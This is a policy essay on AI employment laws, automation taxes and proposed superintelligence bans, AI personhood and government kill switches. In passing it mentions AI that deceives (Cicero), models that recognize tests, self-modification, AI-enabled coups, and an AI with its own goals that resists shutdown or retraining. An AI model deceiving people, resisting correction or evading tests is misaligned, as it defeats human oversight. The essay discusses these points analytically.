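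The Burning Glass figure of 1.5 million comes only from a comparison with the past, so it includes the effects of anything that changed after 2019. The report's researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes.

The data also cover different people. ADP's sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many workers in exposed occupations, and it shows a larger employment gap than national surveys do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this discrepancy comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. The gap shrinks when they control for workers' education, but that is hard to interpret. If AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, the control removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

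Job advertisements are weaker evidence. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business reported in *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) that entry-level posts made up 12.6% of American job advertisements in 2025, higher than in any recent year outside the post-pandemic surge. Burning Glass found that in the year to June 2026 the entry-level share was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but only in industries that use AI heavily. Employers can also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling, and AI has made advertisements easier to write.

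None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes. The French researchers measured firms' AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some differences in trend that predate ChatGPT. Interest rates are another possible explanation, but they peaked well before mid-2026 and the American gap kept widening. It is also hard to see why they would spare older workers in the same occupations. AI probably explains a meaningful part of the decline in entry-level hiring in both countries, but there is no good evidence so far that it has reduced total employment.

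### Laws that keep a person in the decision

California's SB 947 regulates how employers use software to discipline or fire people, but it leaves them free to replace people with software. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described his bill as the first of its kind in the nation. The law takes effect in 2027.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to fire or discipline an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the output with the information behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee receives a written notice that software played the main part in the decision and can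 ask for a description of the personal data it used, according to National Law Review.

The definition of an automated system is broad enough that a simple attendance formula could qualify. It includes any score, classification or recommendation that comes from statistical modeling or data analytics and helps a manager decide. National Law Review gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence when her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. Cases like this are the strongest argument for human review, because the reviewer has a fact that the software lacked.

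Much will depend on how "primarily" is interpreted. A manager who reads a score and adds two sentences of her own could argue that she relied mainly on her own judgment and so owed no corroboration or notice. The law is also much narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, evaluation, promotion and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees. Restoring hiring might have made the selection of applicants fairer, but it would not have made employers open more junior posts.

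Some states go further and reserve a task for a qualified person, allowing software only to assist. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy through AI and bars therapists from letting it make therapeutic decisions. Therapists may still use it for scheduling, billing and, with the patient's consent, notes. Another Illinois law bars community colleges from using AI as the sole source of instruction in place of a faculty member, but allows teachers to use it in their courses.

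California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, limits automation in health insurance where a decision could hurt the patient. Software may approve treatment by itself, but only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change it on the ground that the patient doesn't need it.

Many people who want a therapist can't find or afford one, so under assist-only laws the alternative to a chatbot is often no therapy. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth published a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness. Participants with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than those of people on a waiting list. Clinicians supervised the trial, so it is a poor guide to how an unsupervised commercial product would perform. Still, a state that bans such products outright protects patients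 from bad ones but also denies them any good ones. Illinois also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so its law does little to protect a teenager who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

### How well people check the software

Automation bias can reduce a required human decision to a signature. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A licensed physician had signed every denial, which is roughly what a law limiting AI to an assisting role would require.

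In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and often can't tell which is which. He also argued that oversight rules can make things worse by giving a flawed system an appearance of legitimacy and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto a junior employee. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that people can oversee it as intended.

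More recent experiments support him. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. The participants were choosing among strangers for imaginary jobs, and a manager who must fire someone she knows has more reason to question a recommendation. But she also has reasons to accept it, since she has a quota to meet and possibly a boss who paid for the software.

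Supporters of human review should be more troubled by a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, more decisions will fall into the second group.

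That weakens the argument that human review improves accuracy, but there are two other arguments for it. A reviewer can find facts that never reached the software, like the protected leave, and an employee can question a named person about a dismissal. SB 947 serves both purposes better than a rule requiring only a signature would, because the reviewer has to point to evidence. To find out whether reviewers are really reviewing, a legislature could require employers to report how often they overrule the software, or to insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. An override rate near zero over thousands of cases would need an explanation.

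### Disclosure

In March 2025, New York added a question to the form that employers must file before a large layoff, asking whether technological innovation or automation contributed. An employer who answers yes must name the technology. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices in nearly a year and that none had answered yes.

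Zero is not a believable estimate of AI's role, but employers did not necessarily lie, because AI is seldom the only reason for a layoff. A firm might lose a customer, cut a department and expect software to cover part of the work, and its lawyers can honestly call that a restructuring. Employers also have reason to overstate AI's role. The French Treasury notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about AI than about falling sales. An executive could plausibly blame AI on a call with investors and still leave the box blank.

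California's SB 951 requires more than ticking a box. From January 2027, if AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must give the number of jobs lost to it, the occupations and locations, the functions that will be automated and the type of technology, under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement." National Law Review advises employers to document how far automation contributed to each cut and to keep their public explanations consistent with the notice. As that advice suggests, the law might work better than New York's question because journalists, unions and shareholders can compare a specific statement to a state agency with what the company said elsewhere.

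The law's weak point is still the phrase "substantial part", because the employer is the first to judge whether it applies. An employer who gives no notice owes back pay and faces a penalty of up to $500 a day. One who gives notice on time but falsely blames the economy is much harder to catch. The bill as introduced would also have given workers more protection by requiring 90 days' notice of AI layoffs (analyzed in Fisher Phillips, 2026). The enacted law leaves the period at 60 days, so its main effect will be on what the state knows about AI layoffs.

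### Taxes and subsidies

Taxes change the prices a company compares when it decides between a worker and a machine. If a worker earns $60,000, the employer's 7.65% payroll tax brings the cost to $64,590 before benefits. Software that does the job equally well for $62,000 is then cheaper, even though it costs more than the worker's salary. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labor in the 2010s. They put the rate for equipment and software at about 10%, falling to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Congress has since made the immediate write-off of new equipment permanent.

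In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. The estimate predates generative AI and depends on how readily firms swap people for machines when prices change, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The case for intervening is strongest when automation saves a company money without making it much more productive. Automation creates jobs elsewhere partly by lowering prices, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things. Genre and Parpais analyzed a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, which expected AI to raise productivity and slightly reduce employment over three years but did not expect to cut their prices significantly. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu's models give much lower productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson's. If Acemoglu is right, workers would lose jobs to AI and get little benefit in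 return.

Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson turned this argument into policy proposals in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They want the tax on hiring and training a worker to match the tax on equipment or software that could do the same work. They would also fund research on technology that makes workers more capable, limit workplace surveillance, and set up a center of AI expertise inside the federal government. The center would advise public schools and health programs on whether tools sold as aids to teachers and nurses actually help them. Public purchasing may be the most practical part of the plan because it needs no new regulator. A veterans' hospital system, for example, can decline to buy software that doesn't help its nurses.

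A tax on automation itself is harder to justify. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that the best tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7%, because a higher tax would reduce output too much for the gain in equality. A government must also decide what counts as a robot or as automating software, and firms can avoid the tax by buying the service from abroad. South Korea's 2017 change, which the press called the world's first robot tax, only reduced a tax credit for investment in automation. Lower payroll taxes avoid the definition problem because they make all workers cheaper to employ, regardless of the software they use. But in the United States those taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so the lost revenue would have to be replaced.

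Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would instead spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. His proposal assumes that paid work remains worth preserving. Income and ownership schemes for a world with little paid work belong with the laws for superintelligence.

### Can a law tell automation from augmentation?

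Proposals to favor augmentation draw heavily on Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish it from a person. Brynjolfsson argues that machines designed to imitate people make good substitutes for them, and that workers lose their bargaining power when machines replace them. Losing economic power means losing political power too, so workers can't insist on a share of the gains, and the people who hold power have no reason to change course. In his account, augmentation keeps workers indispensable, so they can still bargain.

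He also argues that most of the rise in living standards since ancient Greece came from doing things that nobody could do before. If an inventor had automated every task the ancient Greeks performed, from weaving to making pottery, people would have had a great deal of leisure and plenty of pots, but no antibiotics, telephones or aircraft. Engineers still have reason to favor machines that imitate people because matching a person is an obvious benchmark, executives because cutting staff is an obvious saving, and tax writers because tax revenue from capital is politically hard to raise.

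Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that the same technology can automate one worker's job and augment another's. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets for an exam called the Knowledge. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but let many other people who could drive but didn't know the streets earn money from driving. A government that discouraged automation to protect workers would have protected the better-paid taxi drivers at the expense of the worse-paid newcomers.

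*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Novices gained the most and the best agents hardly anything, partly because the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. This is a clear case of augmentation, but if the number of customer problems stays the same, about 87 agents with the assistant can do the work of 100 without it, and the most experienced agents have less bargaining power when they ask for a raise.

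Brynjolfsson's later payroll research gives the best reason to keep the distinction anyway. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI use mostly replaced tasks and held up where it mostly complemented them, which suggests the distinction is meaningful. However, that research classifies occupations by averaging a large number of past conversations. A tax inspector would have to classify one company's purchase before anybody knew how staff would use it, and use changes over time. The terms are also unsettled. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors have replaced "augmentation" with "complementary usage" because "augmenting" has a different technical meaning in growth theory.

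Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb therefore have the better argument against a general tax or ban, but their case against narrow laws is weaker. A court doesn't need a theory of technological change to find out who decided to deny a claim or fire an employee, but it can't easily determine whether a piece of software is good or bad for workers overall.

### Sixty call handlers

A hypothetical company employs 500 people in one building in California, 60 of them as call handlers. In September 2027 it moves all its calls to an AI system and dismisses the 60 call handlers on a single day. The other 440 employees get AI assistants that draft documents, summarize meetings and log what each person produces.

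California's layoff law already required 60 days' notice because the building has at least 75 employees and the company is laying off at least 50 people within 30 days. SB 951 now requires that notice to state that automation will take over answering calls. The 60 handlers learn why they are losing their jobs and the state adds them to its count, but the law gives them no severance, retraining or right to another job.

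SB 947 does nothing for them. Executives compared the price of a call center with the price of a software contract and chose the contract. No system scored or recommended any individual, and the law doesn't ask a reviewer to corroborate a business plan. Small changes to the facts produce quite different results:

| What the company does | SB 951 notice | SB 947 review |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 30 handlers in September and 30 in November | No, fewer than 50 in any 30 days | No |
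| Leaves posts empty as handlers resign | No | No |
| Keeps ten handlers, chosen by software that ranks all 60 | Yes, for the 50 it dismisses | Probably, for each of the 50 |
| Fires an office worker because her assistant's log shows low output | No | Yes, if the log was the main reason |
| Raises everyone's targets once the assistants arrive | No | No |

An employer could easily overlook the ranking case. Software that identifies candidates for a layoff fits the definition of an automated decision system, so a person would have to corroborate each of the 50 outputs before the company relied on them. The dismissed handlers could ask what data the ranking used, which would help anyone who suspected that it penalized sick leave.

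The easiest way around both laws is to leave posts empty, which an employer may do without any bad intent. If 40% of the handlers resign each year, a plausible rate for a call center, the team falls from 60 to 36 after one year and to about 22 after two, without any layoffs or filings. Employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since 2022, while that of their older colleagues has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

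SB 947 gives the 440 who stay some protection if the company later uses the assistants' logs against them. Another new California law, AB 1883, will stop the assistants from inferring whether employees are bored or angry, unless a safety exception applies. Neither law gives employees a say in whether to use an assistant or in what happens to the time it saves. If it saves each of them 5% of the week, the company gains the equivalent of 22 full-time employees, more than a third as many as it dismissed. The company could use that time to serve customers better, or hire 22 fewer graduates over the next few years. The only part of either law that might detect such a drop in hiring is the state's one-off study of AI and hiring.

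## What would a law for life after superintelligence contain?

California's new workplace laws are written for an economy in which employers still need people. Lawmakers who expect superintelligence can't assume that, and they have proposed four kinds of law. The first would prevent or delay superintelligence. The others would settle who owns what AI produces, whether an AI system can hold legal rights, and what governments may do with AI and to the companies that build it. Very little of this has passed, apart from a few state statutes on legal personhood and a Pentagon planning committee.

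### Which choices can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought offer a way to sort these proposals. They argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological change in a decade or less, while courts and parliaments would move at roughly their present speed. If history ran ten times faster, the thirteen days John F. Kennedy had to resolve the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours.

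MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many difficult questions can be left until people know more and may have very capable AI advisers. But they argue that waiting fails if a problem arrives before good advice is available, if the solution takes years to build, or if the chance to act closes early, for instance because one company or government has become too powerful for anyone to constrain. They add that people can agree on fair terms more easily while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

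The same reasoning counts against some early laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse list locking in one group's values among the dangers, and a permanent rule written by lawmakers who barely understand the technology could do that. So a legislator applying their test should ask whether anyone will still be able to make the choice later, and whether the proposed law would let them choose differently.

### Laws to prevent or delay

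The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is in committee in both chambers. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws on frontier models, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year because compute thresholds go out of date.

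During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model, and companies use it to fix dangerous behavior as well as to add abilities. Unless the final text makes an exception, the pause could stop developers from repairing models that millions of people already use.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, which gives the president a good deal of control over its length. A president hostile to AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while a friendly one could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write lenient rules. Sanders's March bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), gives the president less control because only new legislation could end its moratorium.

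After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to change a dangerous system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Some offenders would instead get a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk. Executives could not treat dissolution as a business expense, as they could SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

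Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, has not endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim on September 8. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would create criminal offenses, restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers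 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government backing.

The main objection to a national ban is that other countries would carry on. Sam Raus, a critic of the Sanders bill, expects China to ignore any such rule, and argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) that a domestic ban would leave the United States with worse models to defend itself against hackers. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, replies that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti therefore wants a domestic ban tied to agreements with other governments. Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, no country would gain by building it first. If one government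 could, Raus's worry about falling behind is reasonable, and other governments have the same reason to worry.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the first case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People would keep access to current AI applications. Much of the proposal concerns verification because the two countries don't trust each other. The research ban also covers work that would make the agreement harder to verify.

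Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham now wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. If he is right that AI able to improve itself without people has come much closer in recent months, that is a long time to wait.

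Prevention is the clearest example of a choice that can't wait, because people who lose control of a superintelligence won't get to reconsider whether to build it. That is a reason to act now, but making the ban permanent, as the Sanders ban would be, needs a separate argument. People in 2050 may know how to build such a system safely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's test would leave the decision to them. The treaty would also leave it to them, because it would last only until AI development can proceed without the risks it describes. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, likewise calls for a ban only until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Defenders of a permanent ban can answer that a conditional one gives companies a reason to keep preparing and to lobby for an early declaration that the condition has been met.

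A "permanent" federal ban in the United States would be less permanent than it sounds, because any later Congress could repeal it. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that lifting the ban would take new legislation, which is slow but possible. An early draft of a superintelligence ban in Bloomington, Indiana, came closer to permanence by requiring 95% of eligible voters to agree to a repeal, but the city council removed that clause.

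### Could a court recognize superintelligence?

A model could prove theorems that professional mathematicians have failed to prove and write software better than most engineers. But it might not be able to reliably manage the stock of a small shop, keep a week's appointments straight or tell when a customer is joking. The Sanders bill bans AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", so a court would have to decide whether this model does.

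Such a law would need to list the domains to test and specify which people to compare the model with, since the sponsors' definition, as Common Dreams quotes it, mentions only "human" performance. Suppose an expert witness names 20 domains, and the model beats the average adult in 15 of them and leading specialists in six. The model is then illegal if compared with the average adult but legal if compared with specialists. Another witness could change the result by splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, or by adding ten kinds of practical work.

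A vague definition is a bigger problem in a criminal statute, because American courts strike down criminal laws too vague to give fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that gave judges no reliable way to estimate how much risk a crime posed or how much risk was enough for a longer sentence. A defendant facing 20 years for building something that exceeds humans in "most domains" would cite that case. Prosecutors could cite *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law even though businesspeople had to judge for themselves which restraints on trade were unreasonable. They could also point out that the bill punishes recklessness, so an engineer who honestly and reasonably believed her model fell below the threshold would have a defense.

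An agency could handle the question better than a court, because it could publish the domains, tests and pass marks before anyone broke the law. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable. Even so, the agency would be making the decision that Congress had avoided, and companies close to the threshold would contest its standards.

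Supporters would do better to point to the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" than to defend the definition. According to Roll Call, these characteristics would include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for these abilities without deciding whether a machine is cleverer than people. The theorem-proving model would almost certainly be above the compute threshold, so it would need approval anyway. If it could also rewrite its own code, the department could bar it on that ground, even if it ran the shop badly.

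The precursor list may cover too much. Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that played the board game Diplomacy, misled human opponents about its plans but was nowhere near superintelligent. Peter Park and colleagues later used it as a leading example in a survey of AI deception. The phrase "modify its own functions" could describe an ordinary coding agent that edits its own instructions. Raus argues that a broad ban would stop the improvement of AI models altogether. The precursor list supports that claim better than the definition of superintelligence does, because a model that gets better at biology in general will probably also get better at the dangerous parts of it.

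Sobel's bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers AI that could seriously damage British security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the people in authority. This definition does not compare AI with people, so a model's ability to do a job such as running a shop is irrelevant.

The definition could apply to a hacking tool no more intelligent than the people using it. In late November Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which then took some services offline. Those tools arguably helped to "render ineffective" a public authority. A judge would probably find that delayed benefit payments fall short of serious damage to national security, but might decide otherwise if the target were the police or the power grid. The definition might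 also miss a highly intelligent system that always obeyed its owner, unless the owner's misuse counted.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay from Stress Testing Reality, objects to definitions that refer to the final disaster, such as AI that leads to human extinction, because a court could not apply them until the harm had happened. Sobel's wording and the Sanders bill's clause on disempowering humanity partly avoid this problem because both refer to what a system is able to do. But such abilities are hard to prove, since nobody can let a model try to overthrow a government to show that it could, and models have become better at recognizing tests. It would help to require developers to show that a system lacks the listed abilities, much as drug companies must show that a drug is safe. The approval stage in the Sanders bill could work this way if the department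 wrote its rules to require it.

Bloomington's ordinance has no such mechanisms. Passed by the city council in early November, it covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" and able to improve itself. Its author, Dave Rollo, acknowledges that the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about the threshold, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Rollo wants hundreds of cities to pass similar bans until Congress has to respond, which is a sensible way to send a message even though such bans are poorly suited to regulating laboratories.

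The Future of Life Institute's statement sets the strictest standard, requiring that a system "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*).

| Definition | Does it cover the theorem-prover that can't run a shop? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's early September summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Probably | May cover products already on sale |
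| Bill as introduced: exceeds people across most domains | Depends on the people and the domains | No agreed way to count |
| Future of Life Institute: outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks | No | A developer could leave one weakness unrepaired |
| Bloomington: vastly outperforms any human and improves itself | Probably not | No test and no tester |
| Sobel: able to defeat human authorities | Only if it has that ability | May cover ordinary hacking tools |

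So a court could not confidently apply the headline definition to such a model. The ban would still restrict it through the compute threshold and the precursor list, the parts of the bill that most need careful drafting. Critics see this as confirmation that the law would regulate today's AI industry under the name of superintelligence. Supporters can fairly reply that a ban would be useless if it took effect only when everyone agreed superintelligence had arrived.

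### Who owns what AI produces

If machines did most paid work, people would lose their wages and governments would lose revenue at about the same time. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply roughly four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from pay. Proposals for a post-labor economy try to replace people's lost income, the tax base or both.

In June Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' stock and put the shares in a public fund. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Paying $1,000 each to about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, or about 5% of the fund, which is an optimistic but not absurd return.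 One analyst called the idea "nutty", and critics predict that companies would move abroad.

The best feature of public ownership is that it pays when people need the money. If AI replaces most workers, AI companies should be very valuable and the fund will be rich. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall but people will still have jobs. But a government that owns half of an industry has an interest in its profits, and might regulate it more gently. The payments may also be too small to live on, as Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident only $1,000 in 2025.

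A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would have to be much larger. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. Economists have tested the idea only in economies where people still work. The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked a little over an hour a week less than people who received $50 a month. That drawback is modest now and would hardly matter if employers had little work to offer.

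Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that governments might take about 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Each $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, or about $9 per American, so the AI industry would have to be vastly larger before such a tax could support anyone. Computing power is easy to meter, but a tax on it would apply to a cancer researcher's model as much as to a call center's, and companies can buy computing abroad. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) that governments should rely more on taxing consumption as wages shrink. They would tax AI systems more heavily only later, if those systems came to use a large share of the economy's resources for their own purposes.

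Companies could also commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy, as *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes. In its illustrative schedule, the duty begins when a company's annual profits reach 0.1% of world output, which is now somewhat over $100 billion. The promise costs a company little while such profits seem unlikely, but becomes more expensive the longer the company waits to make it.

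OpenAI's history shows how easily a company can drop such a promise. In 2019 it limited what investors could earn and assigned anything above the limit to its nonprofit parent. It removed the limits when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a stake of about 26%. A statute or a contract that outsiders could enforce would have been harder to drop.

Most of this can wait, because legislators can set tax rates and payments once they see what happens to wages, and governments can move quickly when they have to. In 2020 the US Treasury began depositing pandemic payments about two weeks after Congress approved them. Ownership is harder to postpone, because the people who would lose by a later change gain the money and influence to block it. Norway claimed the resources under its continental shelf in 1963, six years before drillers found its first giant oil field, and set up its oil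 fund only in 1990. The equivalent for AI would be to establish a modest public stake or an enforceable windfall duty now and decide later how to spend the money. A 50% stake goes well beyond what the test requires, and would secure nothing if the companies left.

### Whether an AI can be a person

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so the status doesn't depend on being human or having feelings. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. All three laws are in force. They also cover rivers, plants or animals, and legislators seem to have worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature at least as much as about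 software.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and make their owners or developers responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill will lapse when the legislative session ends this December unless lawmakers pass it first.

The best argument for these laws is that if an AI could be a defendant, a company might let a system with no assets take the blame. California's AB 316 deals with that problem without mentioning personhood, by barring defendants from blaming the AI. A ban on personhood also leaves a gap. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that someone could in effect give a program control of a legal person by forming a limited liability company, binding it by contract to follow the program's instructions and then resigning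 as its last member. Other scholars doubt that this works, since many states dissolve a company that stays without members for long.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AIs legal rights. They consider an AI that has its own goals and knows that people may switch it off or retrain it at any time. Such an AI has little to lose from a fight, and the people who fear it have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that if the AI could own property and enforce contracts, both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict. But an AI that can own property can also grow richer than the people it trades with, and the argument assumes that courts could still enforce judgments against a very powerful system.

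The other argument for rights concerns the AI's own interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. No legislature can settle that question by declaration, as Ohio's bill tries to do.

Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, refusing AI systems personhood for now is better than granting it, because a later legislature could still grant it, while withdrawing it would be much harder once AI systems held assets and people depended on contracts with them. But waiting could be harmful if AI systems do turn out to matter morally, because companies might run millions of copies before anyone asks whether they do, and industries built on that labor would resist a change. A statute could deny personhood until a fixed date and fund research on AI welfare, without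 taking a position on sentience. None of the state laws does this.

### What governments may do

Some proposals would give governments new powers over AI in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a similar proposal in Britain, which supporters hoped would put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The British government has rejected a kill switch, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that one could work only with international agreement on when to use it. That seems too strong, since a country can switch off the data centers on its own territory, though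 it can't do much about a model running elsewhere.

S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would go further if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, which CongressDocket's summary defines by a threshold of 10^26 operations. The department would then develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Nationalization would end the commercial race inside the United States, but it would also put the country's most powerful technology under the president's control.

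*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that danger. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Davidson and his coauthors argue that AI could do their work, which would remove the need to persuade them. They recommend rules that require military and government AI to follow the law, prevent any single person from controlling it, and let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties.

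American law contains little of this. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broader bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns the Defense Department and went to the Armed Services Committee.

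Limits on government are the most urgent of these proposals. A leader who has already replaced reluctant officials with obedient software has no reason to sign a law against it, but today no party can be sure it will be in office when the technology matures, so each has a reason to support limits. Emergency powers also have to exist before the emergency, because drafting a shutdown order takes longer than a fast-moving system would allow. Passing those powers before the limits would be a mistake, because a leader who already held them would have no reason to accept limits. A kill switch statute could set a short expiry on each order and require a judge to review it within days.

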